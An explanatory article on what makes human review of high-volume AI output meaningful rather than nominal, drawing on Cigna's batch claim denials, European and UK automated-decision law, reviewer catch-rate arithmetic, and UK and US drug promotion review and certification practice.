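# Meaningful human review of high-volume AI output, and what drug promotion review teaches about it

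## What human review adds and when it is only nominal

In human review of AI output, a person examines what a model has produced before an organisation releases it or acts on it. Insurers use it to check claims decisions, employers to check rankings of job applicants, and many kinds of companies to check letters, web pages and customer answers drafted by language models. A reviewer may stop an error the model made. The reviewer's name on the record also gives customers, courts and regulators a person to hold responsible. Much of the trouble with human review arises because the name stays on the record whether or not the reviewer ever stops an error.

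High volume makes the problem worse, because a model can write more in an hour than a reviewer can read in a month. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. An organisation in that position can hire more reviewers, send them fewer items, or let each check become less thorough. The last option costs least, and the paperwork looks the same afterwards.

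### Cigna's batch denials

A well-documented example from American health insurance predates generative AI. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by Patrick Rucker and colleagues at ProPublica in March 2023, describes how one of the largest US insurers handled low-cost medical claims. In many states, a company doctor called a medical director must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness, and queued the mismatches for denial. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to internal documents, the medical directors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two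 months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna disputes the timing. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of a later lawsuit set out their positions, the company's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another. The doctor's remark does not match it exactly either, since 50 claims in 10 seconds is a fifth of a second per claim. But the reporters also saw a monthly scorecard with the number of cases that each medical director had handled, and those counts allow a check that does not depend on anyone's stopwatch. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain 1,152,000 seconds. Had she done nothing else in those two months, she would have had nine and a half seconds per claim. (The counts themselves rest on the spreadsheet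 and on former Cigna doctors, who said that they represent total denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.)

In nine and a half seconds, a doctor can compare a procedure code with a diagnosis code, which the software had already done, but can't open a patient's file. According to Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, nobody was meant to open it. He told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Its lawyers wrote in the court filing that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before they approved a denial. On either account, the doctors worked from roughly the same facts as the software.

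In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, and its officials considered adding the test to the list. They estimated that the company would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test before a doctor had seen any of those claims.

The company's serious defence, which Muney also offered, is that the list picked out claims it was entitled to refuse. Even if nearly all of the 300,000 denials were correct under the patients' plans, they were correct because of the list, and the doctors' signatures were no evidence of whether they were correct. The reporters followed one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whom Cigna had refused $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One reversal does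 not show how common such errors were, and appeals could not have shown it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never have been reviewed again.

Politicians took up the story quickly. By May 2023, as ProPublica reported, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had joined state and federal regulators in examining the system. Its chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. (Those plans are a different line of business, and people probably appeal their strongest cases, so nobody should carry the 80% over to PxDx.)

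Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty of loyalty and care under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and had broken California's unfair competition law. Judge Dale Drozd objected to reading the plan to require only that "a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Courthouse News). He was deciding only whether the patients had a case to argue. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

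No court has yet established what the doctors did. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the suit may proceed as a class action, and the court's schedule had trial starting on 30 November 2027. A parallel suit is running in Connecticut. In Arizona, a law that took effect on 30 June 2026 requires a medical director to individually review any denial of advance approval that is based on medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, but the provision sets no minimum time for the review.

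### Meaningful and nominal review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, knowledge, information and authority to change the outcome, and catches errors at a known rate. It is nominal when an organisation records it as done but would release nearly the same errors without it.

The definition of meaningful review needs both its conditions and its result. Cigna's medical directors had knowledge, as physicians, and on paper they had the authority to refuse to sign, but they were short of time and information. Other reviewers may lack authority. A junior editor with ample time and every reference adds little if the marketing director can publish over her objection. Even a reviewer who meets every condition may still miss most errors, because people tire and come to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias), so the definition must also cover the share of errors the reviewer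 catches. That rate has to be *known*, because the signature looks the same whether the reviewer catches nine errors in ten or two.

Review is nominal if removing the reviewer and releasing everything the model produced would barely change the number of errors that reach the public. This can happen even when reviewers work hard and everyone acts in good faith, and the reviewers may not know it. Nominal review doesn't imply that the output is bad, since almost any reviewer would make little difference if the model were very accurate. In that case the organisation may reasonably drop the review and say so, but it can't offer the reviewer's signature as a reason to trust the output. Treating nominal review as effective can also do practical harm, because a company that trusts its reviewers may not test its model as hard as it would if it knew nobody was checking.

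### The legal tests

European and British legislators first dealt with nominal review in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a ride-hailing account. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

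Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that puts a person somewhere in the process can therefore argue that the article no longer applies, so the cheapest way to comply is to hire someone to approve the output without reviewing it. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this. In guidelines finalised in 2018, they wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and not a "token gesture", that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output, with no actual influence on the result, does not count.

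Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that people reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, the court found on the facts in April 2023 that these reviews were only a symbolic act. That October, Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not complied with the ruling.

A much larger sanction followed in 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which had passed on the original complaints, gives the ground in *Automated decisions* as a "complete absence of human intervention". Because the Dutch authority was punishing the lack of any review, its decision gives little guidance on how cursory a review may be.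 Uber has appealed and, according to a report carried by Euronext, says it never automated permanent deactivations.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define the phrase, but it required anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of a person from their data). It also allowed the responsible minister to declare by regulation what is or is not meaningful involvement in particular cases. When a significant decision about someone is made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such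 as health records. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The regulator, quoted by Inside Privacy, says they replace "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards".

The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the outcome. A reviewer with a screen of fifty claims and a submit button has that opportunity. Parliament evidently distinguished between giving a person the chance to intervene and having a person take part, and it chose the stricter wording for everyone else.

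How much stricter is still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published its reading for consultation on 31 March 2026 in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which is to inform a later statutory code on AI. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A lawyers' summary on the Chambers and Partners site describes the working test as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It had also spoken to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, found that they often rely on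 the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the side of design. Under Article 14, whoever builds a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
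- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are not yet binding, because an amendment in force since July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

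These tests are also of limited use to an organisation that publishes generated text, because most of that text is not a decision about a person and much of it is not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 50 of the Act does cover such text when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that a machine wrote the text, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article sets no standard for how good the review must be.

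All of these rules require the reviewer to have authority, competence, access to the data and a chance to act in time. These requirements are sensible, and an inspector can verify most of them from job descriptions and system logs. But none of the rules requires an organisation to find out what share of errors its reviewers stop, and none sets a minimum time per item or a maximum number of items per day. A company could therefore meet every condition with a reviewer who catches one error in five.

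### Catch rate, false alarm rate and override rate

The override rate, the share of all items that a reviewer rejects or changes, is a poor guide to whether reviewers catch errors. When organisations do measure human review, it is the easiest figure to get because the software logs it automatically. It also seems to show that reviewers are thinking for themselves.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective and 9,800 are sound. Reviewer A stops 90% of the defective outputs (the catch rate) and wrongly stops 2% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). Reviewer B has a catch rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 3.5%.

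| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects stopped | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| Sound items wrongly stopped | 196 | 343 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 376 | 383 | 0 |
| Override rate | 3.76% | 3.83% | 0% |
| Defects released | 20 | 160 | 200 |

B releases eight times as many defects as A, but a manager who sees only the override rates would think the two were equally careful, and might even prefer B.

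The reason is visible once the override rate is written out. Let p be the share of items that are defective, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

For A this is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0376, and for B it is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.035 = 0.0383. When defects are rare, p is small, so the override rate depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the catch rate. With 2% of items defective, an override rate of 3.8% is compatible with a reviewer who catches every defect and wrongly stops 1.8% of the sound items, and equally with one who catches none and wrongly stops 3.9%. A difference of about two percentage points in the false alarm rate can therefore offset any difference in the catch rate.

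The override rate is useful only as an upper limit on the share of defects a reviewer catches. A reviewer cannot stop more defects than the total number of items stopped, so if 2% of the output is defective and the reviewer overrides 0.5% of it, the catch rate is at most 25%. A very low override rate therefore means either that the output is very clean or that the review is close to nominal. To tell which, someone has to find out how many items were defective, by a slower independent check of a sample or by slipping known errors into the queue.

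B's review does better than chance. The 383 items B stops include 40 defects, while 383 items picked at random would include about eight. Whether that is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B wrongly stops between eight and nine sound items for every defect caught, compared with about one for A. If a released defect does ten times the damage of a needless correction, B's review comes out slightly ahead before counting B's salary, and probably behind after. If a released defect could injure a patient, even B may be worth paying for, though the money would be better spent finding out why B misses 160 defects. No single catch rate separates nominal from meaningful review in every setting, so an organisation has to decide beforehand what share of defects it needs its reviewers to stop, and then check whether they do.

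### Drug promotion as a precedent

Drug companies are among the few businesses that have long had to run this kind of review at volume. For decades they have put each advertisement, web page and slide deck for a prescription medicine before medical, legal and regulatory reviewers, and in the UK a named and qualified person must sign that they have examined the final form. Their experience is useful here because the items are many and the reviewers are skilled people, such as doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, who work under commercial pressure from colleagues with a launch date to meet. The failures are also public, which is rare. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority in the UK and the Food and Drug Administration in the US publish what companies got wrong, often in enough detail to show where the review broke down. The comparison is weak in other respects. People have traditionally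 written the material, so a reviewer with doubts about a sentence could ask its author where it came from, whereas a model's account of its own sources is itself output that needs checking. The volumes are also far lower, so a committee can spend hours on a single leaflet, while the reviewer of a model's output may have seconds. A catch rate cannot be calculated from the published cases, because they include only errors that got past the reviewers and came to a regulator's notice, and not the errors that the reviewers stopped.

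## How drug companies review and sign off promotional material

A drug company's medical, legal and regulatory reviewers make up its promotional review committee, and people in the industry often call their work MLR review. In US companies, according to Dankiewicz's *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, the medical reviewer usually has an advanced degree such as an MD or a PharmD, and judges whether the science is sound and the references support the claims. The legal reviewer, typically a lawyer, covers copyright, fraud, kickbacks and other matters of federal and state law. The regulatory reviewer checks the piece against the FDA's rules on drug promotion and deals with the agency on the company's behalf. Most teams also have a proofreader and an administrator who runs the agenda.

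These people are normally the last to check a piece before its readers see it. The FDA does not require advance approval of promotional material "except in rare instances", according to its *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The UK rules are in a code of practice from the industry's trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). Under the current edition, ABPI (2024), the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints but "cannot approve any materials or activities".

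### From brief to withdrawal

Suppose a company wants a web page telling doctors that its asthma inhaler reduces severe attacks by 40%. The marketing manager starts with a brief that names the audience, the countries, the launch date and how the company will use the page. Reviewers need the brief as well as the text because, in the UK, companies may advertise prescription-only medicines to doctors but not to patients. PMCPA's *Guidance about Certification*, issued in 2016 and since archived, called it a key requirement that the people who sign have all the relevant information, including how the company will use the material.

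The manager or an advertising agency then drafts the page and attaches a reference to each claim. FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* (2022), a guide to filing promotional material with the agency, suggests giving the page and lines of the prescribing information (the FDA-approved description of the drug for doctors), or the page and paragraph of any other source. If the inhaler's reference is "trial report, page 7, second paragraph", a reviewer can find the number in a minute, whereas a reference with only the report's title would force her to search the whole document or trust the drafter. Dankiewicz also recommends a core claims document, which lists the claims in use and can hold their references, so drafters don't have to start over each time. It has to be maintained carefully because a mistake in it will spread to every piece that copies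 it.

Before the page goes to the committee, its owner works through a checklist so that the committee's doctors and lawyers don't spend time on problems such as broken links. The page must have an item code and a date, the reviewers must be able to open every reference, and somebody must have checked the spelling, grammar and format.

The reviewers then comment. Say that 10 in 100 patients on placebo had a severe attack during the trial, against 6 in 100 on the inhaler. The 40% is correct, but some doctors will picture a larger benefit than four patients in a hundred, so the medical reviewer may ask marketing to print both rates. She may also find that the trial enrolled only adults, while the photograph on the page shows a child. The lawyer asks whether the company has a licence for the photograph. The regulatory reviewer notices that the side effects are in pale grey type at the foot of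 the page. Under US rules, an advertisement may be misleading if it does not present risks with "prominence and readability reasonably comparable" to the benefits, and the FDA's own example shows that two words of the same type size can fail this test because of colour and contrast. Reviewers also need to see parts of the page that a visitor may never notice. The advice in Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices*, from a US law firm, is to review a website's structure and metadata too. (The description that appears under a link in search results can state the benefit and leave out the risks.)

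A claim can match its source exactly and still break the rules, so checking the references is not enough. The ABPI Code gives the example of a paper that calls a medicine "safe and effective". A company may not use that quotation, even if it reflects the author's meaning faithfully, because the Code forbids calling a medicine safe without qualification.

Marketing answers each comment by changing the page, supplying better evidence or arguing back, and the committee signs off once the answers satisfy it. In many US companies, the proofreader confirms that the new version includes the requested changes, which Dankiewicz notes often spares the committee a second look. Without a second look, the committee saves time but approves a page it hasn't seen in its final state, and only the proofreader can catch a new error introduced by a correction.

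After approval, the company publishes the page and, in the US, files a copy with the FDA. Someone should compare the live page with the approved version, because a web developer may have moved the side effects behind a second tab. The page also needs an expiry date and a way to remove it sooner if the facts change. PMCPA's *Guidelines on Company Procedures Relating to the 2024 ABPI Code of Practice* (2024) recommends written procedures, with deadlines and named roles, for updating material when the official description of a medicine changes. When the PMCPA finds a piece in breach, the company must stop using it and anything similar, including copies held by printers and agencies and claims that sales representatives make aloud. This is hard to do without a list of where the material went.

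### Ways to organise the committee

Traditionally, the departments review a piece together in a live meeting. They have equal standing, and the piece goes ahead only when all of them agree, so any one of them can stop it. Whittlesey (2020), in *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings*, found that most US companies still gave both legal and regulatory staff a seat and equal responsibility. A meeting suits a new campaign or an unfamiliar claim. The lawyer hears the doctor's objection and may change her own advice, and marketing leaves with one set of instructions instead of three that conflict. However, a meeting takes up hours of several senior people's time, and there is a risk that the others defer to whoever speaks first or most confidently.

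In sequential review, each reviewer passes the piece to the next when finished. The reviewers don't have to find a time to meet, and the company can put the check that takes the least work first, so that a piece with a missing reference goes back before a lawyer has read it. But if three reviewers each need two working days, the piece takes six days instead of the two it would take if they worked at the same time. The last reviewer may also demand a change that undoes something the first one approved, and the piece then has to be reviewed again. A company can avoid much of this by having everyone comment in writing at the same time and meeting only to discuss unresolved points. Whittlesey describes a similar practice at companies where the lawyer joins the meeting only if the others can't follow the lawyer's written comments.

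Some companies have gone further and let the regulatory department decide alone. Whittlesey calls this a "consensus-type model", which is a confusing name because only one department decides. The regulatory reviewer brings in a lawyer only for particular matters, such as a new question of product liability. Marketing gets quick and consistent answers, and everyone knows who is responsible. The weakness is that a non-lawyer has to recognise which questions need a lawyer.

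Under "divide and conquer", the company lists in advance the kinds of material that only one discipline needs to review. In Whittlesey's examples, the regulatory reviewer alone might handle an approved advertisement that needs resizing or a piece that needs new safety information, and a lawyer alone might handle sales training and internal announcements. Either can call in the other if a question comes up. If three reviewers each spend an hour on every one of 1,000 pieces a year, the committee spends 3,000 hours. If 600 of those pieces need only one reviewer, it spends 1,800 hours and can give some of the time saved to new claims.

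The list has to be right, and some of these examples are debatable. Sales training shapes what representatives tell doctors, so an error in it may reach more prescribers than an error on a web page. UK companies have less room to divide the work this way, because the ABPI Code requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify representatives' briefing material and to certify each size and layout of an advertisement separately. These companies can still split up the earlier rounds of comments, but not the final signature.

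### When reviewers and marketing disagree

Disputes often begin when reviewers are unsure which of them should decide a question. Whittlesey asked roughly 30 people in the industry how the legal and regulatory roles differ, and the answers overlapped heavily. Respondents said both roles involve weighing benefits against risks, judging whether a piece suits its audience, and keeping it truthful and balanced. One answer about the regulatory role was "Not clearly defined", and one about the legal role was "To slow down the process".

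Jessica Akers, a lawyer in the industry, describes the consequences in Pharmaceutical Executive. A specialist in one field tries to override a decision in another, nobody knows who has the final say, and the deadline passes while the company picks someone to decide that case. Akers also complains of reviewers who block a piece by calling it a "risk" without defining the risk or offering evidence for it. That complaint is partly unfair, because reviewers are predicting how an official will read a sentence and can rarely prove it. But marketing can reasonably expect them to say which rule the sentence might break and what a doctor might wrongly conclude from it.

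Neither Clause 8 nor the FDA's filing rules set out an escalation route, so companies write their own. Usually, the reviewer and the owner of the piece first try to settle the point between themselves or in the committee. If they can't, the dispute goes to their department heads, and then to a senior executive or a small group, such as the chief medical officer, the general counsel and the head of regulatory affairs. Where the regulatory department reviews alone, Whittlesey found, it typically also makes the final decision. The procedure should specify who decides which kind of question, so that a medical officer rules on whether a trial supports a claim and a lawyer rules on liability. It should also require a short written record of the disputed sentence, both arguments, the decision and who made it. Marketing needs the right to appeal, but if the head of marketing decides the appeal, the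 reviewers can only give advice.

Manatt's lawyers suggest that committee members may comment outside their own fields but should do so selectively, mainly when marketing has signalled that it would welcome the extra views. This is sensible for matters of taste, since having three people rewrite a headline wastes time, but it is a poor rule for errors. A lawyer who sees that a percentage does not match the chart beside it should speak up whether or not marketing has asked.

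UK certification limits what an escalation can achieve, because the signatory certifies what he or she personally believes about the piece. A managing director can decide that a business risk is worth taking, but can't decide what the signatory believes. Clause 8 doesn't stop the company from looking for another signatory who is willing to sign, so a careful company records refusals as well as approvals. The Code also makes one senior employee responsible for the company's compliance, and the PMCPA assumes that this is the managing director or chief executive unless the company has formally arranged otherwise. The executive who settles a dispute may therefore have to answer for the result.

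### Certification under the UK code

Certification was already more than 40 years old when the 2016 guidance described it as a way to make sure that someone carefully examines the final form of each piece. Until 2016 two people had to sign, and since then one has been enough. Requiring only one signature saves work and makes it clear who is responsible, but it removes a reader. It is hard to say how much protection the second reader gave, because two people who each rely on the other may catch little more than one person would.

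The wording in force, on the PMCPA's *Clause 8* page, sets these conditions for promotional material:

- One person certifies the piece on behalf of the company. This must be a registered medical practitioner or a pharmacist registered in the UK, or a UK-registered dentist if the product is for dental use only. The person responsible for developing or drawing up the material may not certify it.
- The signatory certifies the final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made", and the company may not issue the piece before then.
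- The certificate attests that the signatory has examined the final form and believes three things about it: that it complies with the advertising regulations and the Code, that it is not inconsistent with the marketing authorisation (the medicine's licence) and the summary of product characteristics (the official account of its uses, doses and risks), and that it presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully.
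- The company notifies the names and qualifications of its signatories in advance to the PMCPA and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK medicines regulator.
- Somebody must recertify material that is still in use at intervals of no more than two years.
- The company keeps the certificate, the material as certified, and a record of who received it, how, and from what date, for at least three years after the final use.

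If a signatory certified the inhaler page on 1 March 2025, the company would need a new certificate by 1 March 2027. If it took the page down on 30 June 2027, it would have to keep the file until at least 30 June 2030. Even then it would be unwise to delete everything, because the three-year minimum covers the certificates, but the MHRA may ask for details of an advertisement's content and distribution at any time.

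The Code is self-regulation that applies in addition to the law. Members of the trade association must follow it, and more than sixty other companies have agreed to. The PMCPA expected to start discussing an update to the Code with the industry later in 2026 and to do most of the work in 2027 (PMCPA, 2026).

The notes to the Code explain how the requirement of a final form applies to printed material. The signatory can certify the electronic version, but nobody may use the printed copies until someone has examined and signed one to confirm that it matches. A skilled proofreader can do this check, which is separate from the doctor's or pharmacist's judgement about whether the content is true.

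Websites are harder to review because their parts can change from one visitor to the next. A page with five slots, and four different approved texts for each, has only 20 texts but 4⁵ = 1,024 possible versions. Under the Code, each part must be acceptable on its own, and the company must consider the context in which it will appear, but the signatory need not certify every combination. This makes certification feasible, but it means that two texts that are harmless alone could still mislead when they appear side by side, such as a claim about adults next to a patient story about a child.

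The PMCPA's guidelines give two options for certifying sales representatives' emails. A signatory can certify each email, or certify a template in advance with instructions about which fields the representative may change, such as the recipient's name. The template works because these changes can't alter what the email claims about the medicine. If the template had a free-text box, the certificate would not cover what the representative wrote in it.

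Every certificate needs a reference number that also appears on the piece, to show which version the signatory approved, and each item should have its own number. Other material gets lighter treatment. Educational material for patients needs a certificate that it complies with the Code. Press releases and replies to unsolicited questions from the public need no certificate, and a suitably qualified person who is neither a doctor nor a pharmacist may examine them.

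When choosing a signatory, a company has to consider product knowledge, experience, length of service and seniority, and the signatory needs detailed, current knowledge of the Code. The guidelines advise companies to assess their signatories' knowledge and experience, preferably with tests, and to keep the results. These tests measure whether signatories know the rules, and someone can pass them and still miss a wrong number in a piece. Clause 8 sets no minimum time for examining a piece and no limit on how many pieces a signatory may certify in a day.

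### Filing in the United States

No US rule requires a company to have a promotional review committee. Akers describes the committee as an "industry practice" that developed because of government scrutiny. Federal regulations do require a company to submit specimens of its promotional labelling and advertisements to the FDA when it first distributes or publishes them (eCFR, *§ 314.81 Other postmarketing reports*). Each submission includes a completed Form FDA 2253 and a copy of the drug's current professional labelling.

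The form is short. According to FDA (2021) instructions, the company lists each piece with its own identification code, a description, the type of material, the main audience (professionals or consumers) and the date of first use. It also gives the date and number of the current labelling, so the FDA can see which version of the official facts the piece should match. If a website has separate sections for doctors and patients, the company files them separately. The agency encourages companies to add a copy with each claim cross-referenced to its source, but does not require one. In slides on electronic filing, FDA (2019) explained that companies mark a revised piece "Replace" and a withdrawn one "Delete".

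The "responsible official or agent" who signs the form answers the FDA's questions about the filing, and need not have read the piece. The form has no field for who reviewed the piece, whether they were qualified, or what they objected to. British regulators, by contrast, know in advance who may sign for a company, but normally see a piece only when they ask for it or someone complains. The FDA receives every piece, but the company files it at first use, so doctors may already be reading an error by the time the agency gets its copy.

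Companies can ask the FDA to comment on promotional material before they use it. For the main launch materials of a new drug or a new use, the FDA takes five working days to check that the request is complete, then aims to comment within 45 calendar days. It takes longer if the claims go beyond the labelling and the reviewers have to consult other experts. Companies must submit material in advance for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants early on less complete evidence of benefit. They must submit material for the first 120 days on the market while the FDA is still reviewing the drug, and later material at least 30 days before use.

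### What the audit trail contains

Most companies now run the process in software that records each step. In the US, Part 11 of the FDA's regulations sets the standard for such records. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Later changes must not hide earlier entries. Where appropriate, the system must also enforce the order of steps, so that nobody can release a page before it is approved. Only authorised people may sign, and the company must have written policies that hold them responsible for actions taken under their signatures. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning is useful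 in a committee, because one person may have judged the medical claims while another only corrected the punctuation.

Part 11 covers less of the committee's work than one might expect. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the FDA announced that it would interpret the rule narrowly, applying it to records that another FDA rule requires and to records that a company submits. A document that only helped to prepare a submission is not covered unless another rule requires the company to keep it. An electronic Form 2253 filing is therefore covered, but the committee's comments and earlier drafts may well not be. The FDA also said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own audit trail requirement for the time being, although it would still enforce the rules on access, authority and signatures. A company that keeps a complete history of its reviews may therefore be doing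 so mainly to protect itself.

In the UK, people call the file for one piece of material its job bag. A complete one, in either country, would hold:

- the brief, with the intended audience and use;
- every version, with its author, date and reference number;
- each claim's reference, with the passage that supports it;
- every comment, with the reviewer's name and the time, and what marketing did about it;
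- any escalation, refusal or overruled objection, with the reasons and the name of the person who decided;
- the approval or certificate, with the signer's name, qualification and the meaning of the signature;
- the final form exactly as released, and the check of the printed or live version against it;
- the date of first use, how and to whom the company distributed the piece, and the FDA filing if there was one;
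- later recertifications, the expiry date, and proof of withdrawal.

With such a file, an investigator can tell who approved which version and when, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Part 11 is meant to make records authentic and to stop signers from disowning them, but a signature from someone who hasn't read the material is just as authentic and just as securely stored as any other.

Timestamps can show that a signatory didn't read a piece. If he opened a 40-slide deck at 16:02:10 and certified it at 16:02:30, he spent an average of at most half a second on each slide, unless he had read it earlier or on paper. A longer interval doesn't prove that he read it, because the deck may have been open while he was at lunch. Comments are better evidence, since a reviewer who writes that the trial excluded children has probably opened the trial report. But a reviewer may also leave thirty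 comments about spelling and line breaks without noticing that a 40% figure comes from a different trial.

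## UK rulings on material that was unapproved, approved late or out of date

A job bag normally stays inside the company. In the UK, some of its contents become public when someone complains to the PMCPA, because the company then has to explain how it approved the piece, and the PMCPA publishes a report of every completed case. The report contains the complaint, the company's response and the reasoning of the Code of Practice Panel, the PMCPA staff who rule on complaints. Companies often give the date of each certificate, what their written procedure required and where their staff departed from it. *New-style case report* (Robinson, 2026), by one of the PMCPA's directors, announced a format in January that reproduces the complaint and the response as annexes, including any typing errors.

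A weakness of these accounts is that companies write them in their own defence. The Panel judges the evidence that the two sides send in and doesn't investigate for itself, and the complainant has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities. A company's admissions are easier to believe than its excuses, because it has little reason to exaggerate the number of its faulty files but plenty of reason to describe a fault as isolated.

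PMCPA received 262 complaints in 2025 and referred 39% of them to the Panel, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Another 27% did not concern a drug company, and the rest mostly lacked evidence or fell outside the Code. Of the 119 cases from 2024 that went ahead, 69 (58%) ended with at least one breach, compared with 74% of the cases from 2022.

The 58% covers only complaints that somebody chose to make and that passed a first screening, so it is not an error rate for drug promotion. Four people made 29 of the 262 complaints in 2025, so the figures also reflect what a few frequent complainants happen to look at. Without a count of all the pieces that companies issued, nobody can work out what share was defective.

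Complaints also don't reliably show which failures are common. A doctor can see that a web page carries an old date, but usually only an insider can tell that a signatory certified a banner after the event where it was displayed. Insiders made only two of the 100 complaints from 2025 that went ahead (one was a current employee or contractor, the other a former one), down from 23 of 130 in 2023. So late approval is probably more common than the published cases suggest.

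### Otsuka Europe at two congresses

Otsuka Europe, the UK-based European arm of a Japanese drug company, had a large presence at a psychiatry and neuroscience congress in Barcelona from 6 to 9 October 2018. Its material included slides, invitations, an agenda, an abstract book and a banner stand. In January 2019, someone who claimed to be a recent employee complained. According to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3153/1/19 ANONYMOUS v OTSUKA EUROPE*, the company responded that it had checked the 64 job bags for the congress and found one or more errors in 62. Some items had no certificate or an incorrect one. Signatories had certified others after their first use, and staff had put out some printed items before anyone certified the printed version.

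Staff had opened most of the job bags months earlier, but they did not move some of the material through the approval process until the first day of the congress, and some not until the congress was under way or over. Otsuka promoted both of its medicines in this field jointly with a partner company that used a different approval system, so much of the discussion about approval took place by email. There was also a long debate about whether the material counted as promotional. The material appeared in Barcelona, and the complainant alleged that someone in the medical department had refused to sign it off. The Panel did not rule on that allegation.

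During the congress, some employees realised what had happened and tried to fix it by asking signatories to certify items on site and by photographing printed items for them to check. A photograph may be enough to confirm a banner's wording, but it is less useful for judging whether a delegate can read the small print. The larger problem is that the banner was already on display, so a signatory who found an error could have had it taken down but could do nothing for the doctors who had already read it. Some notes in the approval system left it unclear whether the late signatory was attesting that the item would have been approvable or approving it retrospectively.

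Many of the errors came from people who had already attended face-to-face training on the Code, including its approval standards. Otsuka still promised to retrain all its signatories and everyone involved in congresses, and to review its current material and the congresses planned for 2019. More training helps people who don't know the rule, but the employees who chased signatories around a congress evidently knew that the items needed a signature. It seems more likely that they had run out of time and that nothing physically stopped anyone from printing and shipping an uncertified item.

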